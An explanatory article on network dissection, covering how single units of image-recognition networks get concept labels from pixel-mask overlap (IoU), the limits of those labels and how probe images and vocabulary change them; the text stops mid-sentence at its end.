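# Naming what single neurons detect: network dissection labels and logical explanations

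## What it means to give a neuron a concept name

Network dissection is a method for naming what the individual units of an image-recognition network respond to. A researcher runs a trained network on a large collection of images in which people have outlined things such as lamps, dogs, skies and wheels, notes where in each image a given unit is active, and names the unit after the outlined thing that best overlaps the active areas. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017). Later researchers replaced the single name with a short logical formula that combines several names, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends these formulas to an open vocabulary of concepts.

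The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a much-studied image network, has 512 units. Naming them gives a person a readable list of what is in the layer instead of 512 streams of numbers. How far to trust that list depends on what a name means, which here is narrower than the everyday sense of "this neuron detects lamps".

### Units and activation maps

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer applies filters to this grid. A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The layer places the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, then shifts the block along and repeats. In an example from the course slides of Desai and Li (2025), a 5×5 filter slides over a 32×32 image. It fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so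 it produces a 28×28 grid of values called the filter's activation map. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer treats as a new image with six numbers per position.

Each filter's output forms one channel of the layer. This literature treats the channel as a single neuron and calls it a unit, which is a slightly loose use of the word "neuron". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compares a filter in a convolutional neural network (CNN) to the simple cells of the visual cortex, where many cells respond to a line of the same orientation, each at its own place on the retina. On that comparison, a unit resembles the whole set of matching cells more than any one of them. A unit produces a value at every position of the image, so one can ask where it fires as well as whether it fires.

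The maps get coarser deeper in the network. Some filters move several pixels at a time, such as those in the first layer of AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, which move four pixels per step. Pooling layers shrink the maps further, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines AlexNet-style networks whose maps shrink from 55×55 in the first layer to 13×13 in the fifth. VGG-16's maps start at the full 224×224 pixels and end at 14×14, so each value in a final map stands for a block of 16×16 pixels (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*).

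The value also depends on more of the image than its own block. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the image affects a unit's output by covering small patches one at a time and recording which ones changed it. The architecture of their scene network allows a unit in the last pooling layer to depend on a region 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its output was about 72 pixels wide on average.

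Researchers enlarge a unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image, blending smoothly between neighbouring values, so they can compare it with outlines that people drew pixel by pixel. Enlarging adds no detail, so even if a unit responded perfectly to floor lamps, its map would show a blurred area around the lamp rather than the exact shape of its thin pole.

### Masks and overlap

Researchers run the trained network on a set of annotated images called the probe dataset. The list of things annotated in these images is the concept vocabulary. For each image and concept, the concept mask consists of the pixels annotated with that concept, such as all the lamp pixels. To make the neuron mask, researchers pick an activation threshold, usually set so that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed it, and keep the pixels where the enlarged activation map is above that threshold.

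Now both are sets of pixels, and one can count how far they agree. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number of pixels in at least one of them. In this small image, C marks a pixel that belongs only to the concept mask, N one that belongs only to the neuron mask, and B one that belongs to both:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  C  C  C  .  .  .  .
.  C  B  B  N  N  .  .
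.  C  B  B  N  N  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The lamp covers 9 pixels and the unit fires on 8. They share 4, and 13 pixels belong to one or the other, so the IoU is 4/13, or about 0.31. The four N pixels, where the unit fires outside the lamp, and the five C pixels, where it doesn't fire on the lamp, both lower the score because they increase the denominator but not the numerator. On a real probe dataset, the IoU uses pixel counts summed over all the relevant images, so missing a lamp entirely or firing in an image without lamps also lowers the score.

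IoU is a strict measure, and its usual scores will probably seem too low to a newcomer. Two masks of equal size that share half their pixels score one third. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show thirty selected units from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293. If the masks were equally large, the highest-scoring unit's mask would share about 45% of its pixels with the concept's mask. Low scores come partly from the blur just described and partly from units that fire outside the concept's region, and the score alone does not separate these causes.

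### From inspecting pictures to measuring overlap

The idea of naming units came from looking at pictures. Zhou and colleagues studied what units had learned to detect in a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Scenes make a better test than objects because a network trained to tell dog breeds apart more or less gets the category "dog" from its training labels, while a scene network has no labels for objects such as beds. If one of its units detects beds anyway, the network has learned to detect them because they help it recognise bedrooms.

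For each unit, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with only the active region showing. They wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme on a scale from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three planted images that clearly did not belong checked for careless answers. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. In the scene network's last pooling layer, the researchers counted 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different kind of lamp. Another 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

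This procedure has two problems. The first is the labour it requires. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that human evaluation does not scale to increasingly large networks. The second problem would remain even with unlimited workers. Someone who sees only the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, all of them lamps, learns nothing about the lamps that don't activate it, or about what else activates it slightly less strongly.

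Bau and colleagues wanted to replace inspection with measurement. They wrote in 2017 that visualisations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". Their alternative is to assemble a broad set of concepts that people have labelled, record how each unit responds to them, and quantify the match for every pair of unit and concept. They call this "reminiscent of" the way neuroscientists study biological neurons, and cite a 2005 paper on single neurons in the human brain. The two methods are loosely similar in that an experimenter presents things whose content is known and looks for the ones that activate the neuron. But the network researcher can record every unit on every image, which no one can do with a brain.

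### Three readings of a label

Suppose network dissection labels a unit *dog*. A reader could take this to mean that the unit's firing overlaps with dogs more than with anything else in the vocabulary (best match), that the unit fires only for dogs (exclusivity), or that the network relies on the unit for dogs and would handle them worse if someone switched it off (reliance). Network dissection measures best match. Exclusivity and reliance may also hold, but each needs separate evidence.

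A toy example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how a concept can be the best match for a unit without being the only thing the unit detects. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the first three. Scored on whole images, *pet* has an IoU of 1, *dog* 0.67, *animal* 0.5 and *cat* 0.33. *Pet* is therefore the highest-scoring label if it is in the vocabulary. Without it, the highest-scoring label is *dog*, even though the unit also fires on the cat. *Dog* is then correct as a best match but wrong as a claim that the unit detects only dogs. The older method of inspecting top images couldn't distinguish *pet* from *animal* here, because every image on which the unit fires shows both.

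Bau and colleagues state in the 2017 paper that a unit may detect several concepts and that they report only the top-ranked one. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) likewise notes that a unit can respond robustly to dogs without specialising in them. But the field calls any unit whose best score passes a cutoff a "detector", which suggests that the unit detects only that concept.

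Gale and colleagues tested whether units that network dissection had classed as object detectors were detectors in the literal sense. For units in the image networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they measured how well each unit's activation separated images of its object from all other images. The units missed many images of their object and fired on many images of other things. The researchers concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

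Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper reports a result that seems to show the opposite. Their scene network has a unit labeled *airplane* with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on that unit separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else. The test images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, two of them airplanes.

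The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Suppose the airplane unit's errors split evenly, so that it misses 14.4% of airplanes and fires on 14.4% of other images. With two airplane classes against 998 others of similar size, only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes but would be a very poor airplane detector, and a best-match label is compatible with both facts.

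Observing when a unit fires cannot show whether the network relies on it; that requires changing the unit's output. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues forced single units to output zero and looked for the ones whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts. The top four were units with labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that the network uses these units to recognize ski resorts. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the network uses the snow unit *as* a snow detector, since zeroing the unit also removes its responses to things other than snow.

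A unit that matches a concept well may still have little effect on the network's output. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes methods that describe every neuron, because some neurons are redundant or offer misleading concepts, and a fluent description of one of those misstates what drives the network's decisions. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish between a concept that a neuron in a language model encodes and one that the model uses. They tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, choosing only from those with top scores. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence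 that these played the causal role the explanations suggested. The distinction between encoding and using a concept also applies to image units labeled with masks, but the numbers do not carry over, because this study tested text neurons with free-form descriptions.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Best match is least informative for a polysemantic unit, one that fires for several unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies ImageNet pictures, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible and found whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature shared by cats and cars.

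A unit is polysemantic only if it responds to several unrelated things, and whether things are unrelated can be a matter of judgement. The same network has a unit for dog heads that fires whether the head faces left or right. Earlier layers detect these two visual patterns separately, but both belong to one concept, so the unit is not polysemantic.

A single name cannot fully describe a unit that detects several concepts. If a unit fired equally on three unrelated concepts and covered each of them completely, its IoU with each would be one third, and the label would name whichever scored slightly higher and omit the other two. Mu and Andreas therefore replace the name with a compositional explanation, a short formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They search for a formula that has high IoU with the neuron mask. Network dissection labels one unit in their scene network *bullring*,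 but a longer formula shows that it fires for many kinds of sports grounds.

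## Labelling a unit with one concept, step by step

The 2017 algorithm requires no training and leaves the network unchanged. It runs the probe dataset through the network once, then only counts pixels. Bau and colleagues used the Broden dataset, which has labels for 1,197 concepts. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, so labelling it means scoring about 306,000 unit-concept pairs and keeping the highest-scoring concept for each unit.

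### From activations to a neuron mask

For every image, the researchers store the unit's activation map, which in AlexNet's conv5 is a 13×13 grid, or 169 values. Ten thousand images would give 1.69 million values for a single unit. The activation threshold for unit k, written T_k, is the value that 0.5% of them exceed:

```
P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005
```

Here a_k is the unit's activation at a position picked at random from all positions in all images. In the example, 8,450 values lie above T_k, which is less than one position per image on average. But real units fire unevenly. A grass unit may have fifty active positions in a picture of a golf course and none in a hundred pictures of kitchens.

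Each unit gets its own threshold, set so that every unit counts as firing at the same share of positions, even if one unit's activations seldom pass 5 and another's often pass 100. "Firing" therefore means the activation is high for that unit, and even a unit with weak, scattered responses gets a neuron mask.

Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the map to the size of the image. Each pixel gets a weighted average of the four map values around it, with closer values weighted more. Suppose those values are 8 and 0 in the upper row and 4 and 0 in the lower row. A pixel a quarter of the way across gets 6 from the upper row and 3 from the lower row. If it is also halfway down, it gets their average, 4.5. With a threshold of 4, this pixel belongs to the neuron mask.

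Each map value must first be matched to a pixel in the image. Bau and colleagues place each value at the centre of its receptive field, the region of the image that can affect the value. In AlexNet's conv5, these centres are 16 pixels apart, and the outermost ones are 17 pixels inside the edge of a 227-pixel image. Stretching the grid until its corner values reached the corners of the image would move the outer values up to 17 pixels too far out. The mask would then miss small objects near the border even if the unit had responded to them.

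Finally, the researchers keep every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k. Because the threshold comes from the coarse map, the resulting mask need not cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels. For example, a single active position surrounded by zeros leaves a spot of about 157 pixels if its value is twice the threshold, which is smaller than the 16×16 block it represents. At ten times the threshold, the spot grows to almost 690 pixels. The strength of a response therefore still affects the mask, even though the mask records only whether each pixel is in or out.

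### Summing over the dataset

With M_k(x) for the neuron mask in image x and L_c(x) for the concept mask, the score of unit k on concept c is

```
               Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)|
IoU(k, c)  =  ---------------------
               Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|
```

The bars denote the number of pixels, and ∩ and ∪ denote intersection and union. Both sums are taken over all the images before dividing, so the result is one ratio for the whole dataset.

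One could instead compute an IoU for each image and average the results, but most images contain no lamp and the lamp unit doesn't fire on them, so their IoU is zero divided by zero and has to be assigned a value. A few stray pixels can also lower the average sharply. Suppose ten images each contain a lamp of 1,000 pixels, and the unit fires on 500 of those pixels and nowhere else. In ninety images without lamps, it fires on 10 stray pixels each. The average IoU is 0.05, because each of the ninety images scores zero however few its stray pixels are. Summing the intersections and unions over all images before dividing gives 5,000/10,900, or 0.46, which seems a fairer description of this unit.

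Summing also biases the score towards large regions, because they dominate the count. A unit that fires on close-up lamps but misses every small lamp in the background can still score well.

For each concept, Bau and colleagues also restrict the sums to images with at least one label from the same category (scene, object, part, material, texture or colour). They do this because Broden combines collections that different teams annotated for different purposes. Its texture photographs, for example, have a texture label for the whole image but no object outlines. If a photograph labelled *cracked* shows dry earth with a few tufts of grass, and a grass unit fires on the tufts, a sum over all images would count that correct response as an error because no one outlined the grass.

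If a unit fires on 1,000 pixels in images with object labels, and 600 of them fall on the 2,000 pixels of grass, its IoU for grass is 600/2,400, or 0.25. If texture photographs without object labels also counted, another 500 active pixels there would lower the IoU to 600/2,900, or 0.21.

This fix is somewhat rough because it selects images by category, not by concept. An image with only cars outlined still counts when the concept is grass. When a unit could be labelled with either a texture such as *striped* or an object such as *zebra*, the two scores come from different sets of images, although the activation threshold comes from all the images.

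### Choosing the winner

The highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label, and Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

The concept with the highest IoU may not be the one on which the unit fires most. Suppose the neuron mask has 1,000 pixels across the dataset. The concept *water* covers 2,000 pixels, 400 of which are also in the neuron mask. The two masks together cover 1,000 + 2,000 − 400 = 2,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/2,600, or 0.154. *River* covers 800 pixels and shares 250 with the neuron mask, so its IoU is 250/1,550, or 0.161.

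The unit gets the single label *river*, even though water accounts for 40% of the pixels where the unit fires and river for only 25%. Water has a lower IoU because it is a larger concept, with 1,600 pixels outside the neuron mask compared with river's 550, and each of these pixels lowers the score. The result is fragile, since the label would have been *water* if the neuron mask had shared just 17 more pixels with that concept. At least 350 of the 1,000 active pixels belong to neither concept, so neither label describes what the unit responds to there.

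A reader who sees only "river, 0.161" cannot tell whether the second-best concept scored 0.160, which would make the choice between the two names nearly arbitrary, or 0.02, which would mean that no other concept in the vocabulary came close. Publishing the second-best concept next to the best would require no further computation, because the algorithm has already found it.

Real units also respond to things that one name would miss. Bau and colleagues point out a unit in GoogLeNet that activates on jets and white ellipsoids, and another that activates on horses and dogs.

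### What the output looks like

MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues developed the method, put complete lists of labels on the project's website. One covers conv5 of an AlexNet that learned to classify scenes from the Places photographs. It appears to come from a snapshot about 1.2 million steps into training, well past the 300,000 steps of the baseline network in the 2017 paper. Of the 256 units, 102 pass the cutoff, and they cover 64 concepts. These are some of the entries:

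| Unit | Label | Category | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | car | object | 0.19 |
| 138 | mountain snowy | scene | 0.14 |
| 16 | grass | object | 0.13 |
| 45 | wheel | part | 0.13 |
| 4 | food | material | 0.10 |
| 5 | red | colour | 0.08 |
| 2 | tree | object | 0.06 |
| 70 | chair | object | 0.05 |
| 87 | grass | object | 0.04 |
| 140 | lamp | object | 0.04 (does not pass) |
| 109 | wrestling ring-indoor | scene | 0.01 (does not pass) |

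The car unit's score is unusually high. Of the 102 units that pass, 60 score between 0.04 and 0.06, and only 16 reach 0.10. If the neuron mask and the concept mask were equally large, an IoU of 0.05 would mean that each shares less than a tenth of its pixels with the other. Another 16 units, including the lamp unit, have a rounded score of 0.04 but do not pass, presumably because their unrounded scores are slightly lower.

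Of the passing units, 53 match objects, 35 match textures, and the remaining 14 match scenes, parts, materials and a colour. Six units have the label *grass*, with scores from 0.04 to 0.13, five have *tree* and four have *road*. Several units can get the same label because the algorithm scores each unit separately. Units with the same label may still respond to different things. For example, one grass unit might fire on lawns and another on tall meadow grass, and both would get the same label if the vocabulary has no more specific word.

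Unit 109, at the bottom of the list, has the label *wrestling ring-indoor* with an IoU of 0.01. Every unit has a best-matching concept, even when the match is bad, so without the cutoff, readers of the list could conclude that the network contains a wrestling-ring unit.

Labels can also change from one snapshot of a network to another. The first list labels unit 138 with the scene *mountain snowy*. In MIT CSAIL's list for another snapshot of the same network, the unit still scores 0.14, but its label is the object *mountain*. The unit itself may hardly have changed. This looks like a real instance of the river and water example, where two overlapping concepts are nearly tied and a small shift decides between them.

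Other changes are more substantial. In the journal version of the work, Zhou and colleagues followed individual units through training. Unit 74 matched *road* before *car*, and unit 108 matched *road* before *airplane*. They also took an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet objects and retrained it on Places scenes. Only 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit went from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls, which have little in common except colour.

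### Scoring a whole layer by its unique detectors

Bau and colleagues also measure how interpretable a layer is by counting the different concepts that appear among the units that pass the cutoff. They call this the number of unique detectors, and it is 64 for the AlexNet layer above. Counting the passing units instead would give a layer a higher score for having many units with the same label. For example, in MIT CSAIL's list for one network's fourth layer, 166 of the 384 units pass, but they cover only 20 concepts, and the first 19 entries are all *grass*.

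Two networks can rank differently depending on whether we count their detectors or the distinct objects those detectors cover. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted object detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet. They found 858 after training on ImageNet and 774 after training on Places, so ImageNet seems to produce the more interpretable network. But the ImageNet detectors covered 75 different objects, while the Places detectors covered 84. The most common detectors in the ImageNet networks were for dogs, as one would expect, since many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. For AlexNet, both counts were higher after training on Places (81 detectors of 40 objects) than after training on ImageNet (49 detectors of 21 objects).

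Lists from the project's website show how the number varies with the layer and the training task. All of these are for AlexNet or networks derived from it:

| Layer and training task | Units that pass | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, ImageNet objects | 13 of 96 | 7 |
| Third layer, Places scenes | 101 of 384 | 38 |
| Fifth layer, Places scenes, early in training | 88 of 256 | 29 |
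| Fifth layer, Places scenes, late in training | 102 of 256 | 64 |
| Fifth layer, predicting sound from video frames | 48 of 256 | 21 |
| Fifth layer, learning by moving | 60 of 256 | 16 |
| Fifth layer, predicting the camera's own motion | 37 of 256 | 13 |

The two Places snapshots of the fifth layer differ by only 14 passing units, but the later one has more than twice as many unique detectors because its units match a wider variety of concepts. Early in training, ten units had the label *grass* and at least nine had *sky*.

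The first layer mostly matches textures and colours. Five of its 13 passing units have the label *veined* and three have *red*. Bau and colleagues also found that colours and textures dominate AlexNet's first two layers, while more objects and parts appear in the fifth. One first-layer unit nevertheless has the label *sky*, with an IoU of 0.06. A filter in that layer covers only 11×11 pixels, which is too small a patch to tell sky from a pale wall. The unit probably responds to a simple pattern of colour or brightness that is common in skies.

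The last three rows come from self-supervised networks, which learn from the data itself rather than from human labels. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors in these networks but relatively few object detectors, and none of the networks matched AlexNet trained on Places365, the 365-category version of the scene dataset. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input never contained colour. The researchers suggest that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task.

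Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tend to do better, and training the same architecture on Places gives more unique detectors than training it on ImageNet.

Part of ResNet's lead may come from having more units. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048, compared with 256 in AlexNet's, and more units mean more chances to match some concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They also tested the effect of width by tripling AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units. The wider layer had many more unique detectors, while the network's accuracy at classifying scenes changed by no more than about half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of concepts.

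Training also affects which detectors a network develops, but Bau and colleagues got similar numbers of unique detectors each time they trained the same AlexNet from different random starting weights. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the training photographs. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably lowered the number of unique detectors, even though the network's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

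The number of unique detectors has some weaknesses as a measure of interpretability. A concept counts fully whether its best unit scores 0.041 or 0.19. The count also depends on how fine-grained the vocabulary is. In the late Places snapshot, *skyscraper* counts twice, once as an object and once as a scene, and *dotted* and *polka-dotted* count as different concepts. Textures make up 20 of the 64 concepts counted. The count is more useful for comparing layers on the same probe dataset than for estimating how many things a layer can recognise.

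### The 2020 version

Three years later, Bau and colleagues still compared masks, but they got the concept masks from a segmentation network instead of having people outline the probe images. This separate model predicts which pixels show which thing, and it learned from ADE20K, a dataset of human-annotated scenes.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a summary on the project's website, gives two reasons for the change. Researchers can now use the kind of images the network was trained on without having people annotate them. The method can also be applied to networks that generate images, where nobody can outline the objects in advance because the images do not exist until the network makes them.

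For the scene classifier VGG-16, the probe dataset is 36,500 photographs from Places365 that the network had not seen in training, 100 for each kind of scene. The top 1% of a unit's activations count as firing, compared with the top 0.5% in 2017. The score cutoff remains 0.04.

The vocabulary has 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no scenes or textures. Of the parts, 1,340 are artificial, four for each object class. The researchers split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves so that a unit that fires only on the upper half of a bed, for example, can get a label that reflects this.

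The formula looks different on the page but computes the same thing. If s_c is 1 wherever the segmentation network finds concept c and 0 elsewhere, the score of unit u is

```
             P(s_c = 1  and  a_u > t_u)
IoU(u, c) = ----------------------------
             P(s_c = 1  or   a_u > t_u)
```

Here t_u is the unit's activation threshold, and the probabilities are shares of all pixels in all images. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the 2017 fraction by the total number of pixels gives the same ratio. Images no longer have to be left out of the sums, because the segmentation network checks every image for every concept.

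In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the passing units match 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, they match 28 object classes and 25 parts, so the number of parts peaks slightly before the number of whole objects. Comparing the 93 with AlexNet's 64 would not be fair, because the vocabulary, the images and the activation threshold all differ.

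Bau and colleagues also used the same segmentation models and thresholds to label the units of a network that generates pictures of kitchens. The fifth of its fifteen layers has units for the most object and part classes, whereas in the classifier the last convolutional layer has units for the most object classes. The balance between objects and parts also differs from the classifier's, with 19 of the fifth layer's units matching whole objects and 41 matching parts. A generator's units fire before the picture exists, so "detector" is the wrong word for them. A label like *oven* means that the unit's activity coincides with ovens in the finished picture.

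Automatic masks introduce errors into the reference. On average, the segmentation network's masks have an IoU of 23.4% with human annotations for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the network is as accurate on airplanes as on the average object, a unit that fires on exactly the pixels a person would outline as an airplane will score only about 0.23. Some of the low scores in the 2020 results therefore probably reflect errors in the masks. Mistakes can also raise a score. If the network often labels pale ceilings as sky, a unit that fires on pale ceilings will score higher for *sky* than it would against human outlines.

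## Choosing the probe images and the concept vocabulary

To label a unit, researchers must first choose which images to run through the network and which names a label may use. Both choices strongly affect the labels. When one group of researchers labelled the same network using two sets of images, about half of the units they compared got very different names.

### What Broden contains

Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled", has 63,305 images and labels for 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues built it from five existing collections and used a program to give every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

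| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

The counts add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because a name such as *skyscraper* can belong to two categories.

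The collections use different words for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, ignoring 29 synonyms that were too general, such as *machine* for *car*. They also dropped words for position, so a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels *left front cat leg* is labeled *cat*, *leg* and *black* in Broden. They left out concepts with fewer than 10 images.

Scenes and textures have no outlines, so their labels cover every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a bedroom, even the view through the window counts as *bedroom*. Suppose a unit fires on the bed in every bedroom and nowhere else. If the bed fills a fifth of the average picture, the unit's IoU with *bedroom* is only about 0.2.

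### How common a concept must be

Two masks can share at most all the pixels of the smaller one, so IoU can never exceed the size of the smaller mask divided by the size of the larger. With the usual activation threshold, the neuron mask covers roughly 0.5% of the pixels. For a concept that covers a share c of the pixels, this gives

```
IoU  ≤  c / 0.5%      if c is below 0.5%
IoU  ≤  0.5% / c      if c is above 0.5%
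```

A unit can therefore pass the score cutoff of 0.04 and count as a concept's detector only if the concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels, no matter how well the unit responds to it.

Many rare objects fall below the range. ADE20K and Pascal, the collections with object outlines, have about 30,000 images between them. An object that fills 5% of each image it appears in must appear in about 120 images to cover 0.02% of the pixels. If it appears in only 10, the minimum for Broden, its highest possible IoU is about 0.003, so it can never label a passing unit even though it is in the vocabulary.

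Rare scenes can reach a higher IoU than rare objects because they fill whole images. A scene with 10 of ADE20K's roughly 20,000 images covers 0.05% of the pixels, which allows an IoU of up to 0.1. This advantage probably contributes to odd scene labels such as *bullring*.

Colours have the opposite problem. The eleven colours together cover every pixel, so the average colour covers about 9% and its IoU cannot exceed roughly 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% cannot pass the IoU threshold. This may help explain why the colour label in the AlexNet lists above is *red* rather than a more common colour such as grey or brown.

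### When the right name is missing

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. A low score does little harm, because the reader can see that the label is poor. A missing concept that overlaps with one in the vocabulary is a bigger problem, because the unit may then get a wrong label with a respectable score.

Mu and Andreas found a clear case of a missing concept in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Their search for a three-concept formula described one unit as *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*. After inspecting the images, they concluded that the unit detects vertical rails. Broden has no annotations for vertical rails, so the best available formula was a list of things that have them. The formula makes the unit look polysemantic, because these things have little else in common. Someone who trusted it would expect the unit to fire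 across a whole bus but not on a garden fence.

The same network has other units like this. Unit 14 responds to fences and horizontal lines, but its best single concept is *boxing ring*, with an IoU of 0.038. Unit 27 responds to dome-like things, and its best concept is *cockpit*, with an IoU of 0.032. Both scores are below the cutoff, so in these two cases the reader can tell from the score that the label may be wrong.

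Zhou and colleagues report similar mismatches in AlexNet. People who looked at the top images for one unit described them as "horizontal lines", while the algorithm chose *crosswalk*. For another unit, people wrote "windows" and the algorithm chose *chequered*. The label *crosswalk* is the more misleading of the two because it suggests that the network recognises pedestrian crossings, when it may recognise only stripes.

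Broden has 584 objects but only 47 textures, and it has no category for simple shapes or arrangements of lines. It is especially likely to lack patterns that matter to a network but have no everyday name. Mu and Andreas caution that a missing explanation does not prove that a network lacks the concept.

### One network, two sets of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the probe images matter. They took a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and labelled the units of its last convolutional layer twice, first with 19,733 images from ADE20K and then with 10,103 images from Pascal. With both sets, 123 units passed the cutoff. The main text says that 60 of these got very different labels, while the supplement, which lists all the units, puts the number at 69. That is 49% or 56%. These are some of the pairs:

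| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the images in the two datasets differ. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pictures of the same scene also differ. Bedroom pictures in ADE20K tend to show the whole room, while those in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on the bed.

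The activation threshold also changes with the images. Suppose unit 239 responds strongly to horses and more weakly to pool tables. In a dataset with many horses, horses could account for all of the unit's top 0.5% of activations. In a dataset with hardly any horses, the threshold would drop low enough for pool tables to pass it.

To see how well each dataset represents the network's training images, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the network's final classification layer with one trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original ones 75.7% of the time with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with images from its own bird dataset, the figure was 89.3%. The ADE20K labels therefore seem the safer guide to this scene network, though not by a wide margin.

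### Could both labels be right?

Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the explanation that a unit's two labels are both correct because the unit is polysemantic and each dataset brings out a different concept it detects. They scored each of the 69 units on both of its labels and found only 7 that passed 0.04 for both on the same images. Unit 239, for example, scores 0.069 for pool tables and 0.011 for horses on ADE20K, but 0.0 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses on Pascal.

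Low scores like these are weak evidence, because IoU depends on how common a concept is. If horses cover 0.01% of the ADE20K pixels, for example, no unit can score above 0.02 for them. A score of 0.011 would mean that unit 239 fires on more than half of horse pixels.

Some scores are probably zero only because the two datasets name the same objects differently. In these ADE20K labels, a bus is an *autobus*, an airplane is a *plane* and a train is a *railroad train*. For 18 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is *bus*, *airplane* or *train*, and all 18 score 0.0 for that label on ADE20K, most likely because no pixel there has that name. The naming difference does not explain why the labels disagree, since *autobus* was available for unit 257 on ADE20K and still scored lower than *tent*. But it does mean that only the scores on the Pascal images could have revealed polysemanticity in these units.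 Unit 155 came close to showing it on those images, with 0.038 for *mountain* and 0.058 for *train*.

The seven units that did pass are not especially convincing examples of polysemanticity. Their concept pairs include water and boat, table and wine glass, waterfall and mountain, and bed and curtain. These pairs often appear side by side, so a single blurred active area can overlap both concepts.

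Mu and Andreas's results help here, because they almost certainly studied the same network. They count units from 0 and Ramaswamy and colleagues seem to count from 1, but otherwise the lists match closely. Mu and Andreas's units 2, 7, 21 and 29 are *sea*, *vineyard*, *bookcase* and *house*, and so are units 3, 8, 22 and 30 on the other list. Mu and Andreas also published notes on what their first 40 units respond to, which cover three of the 69 disputed units:

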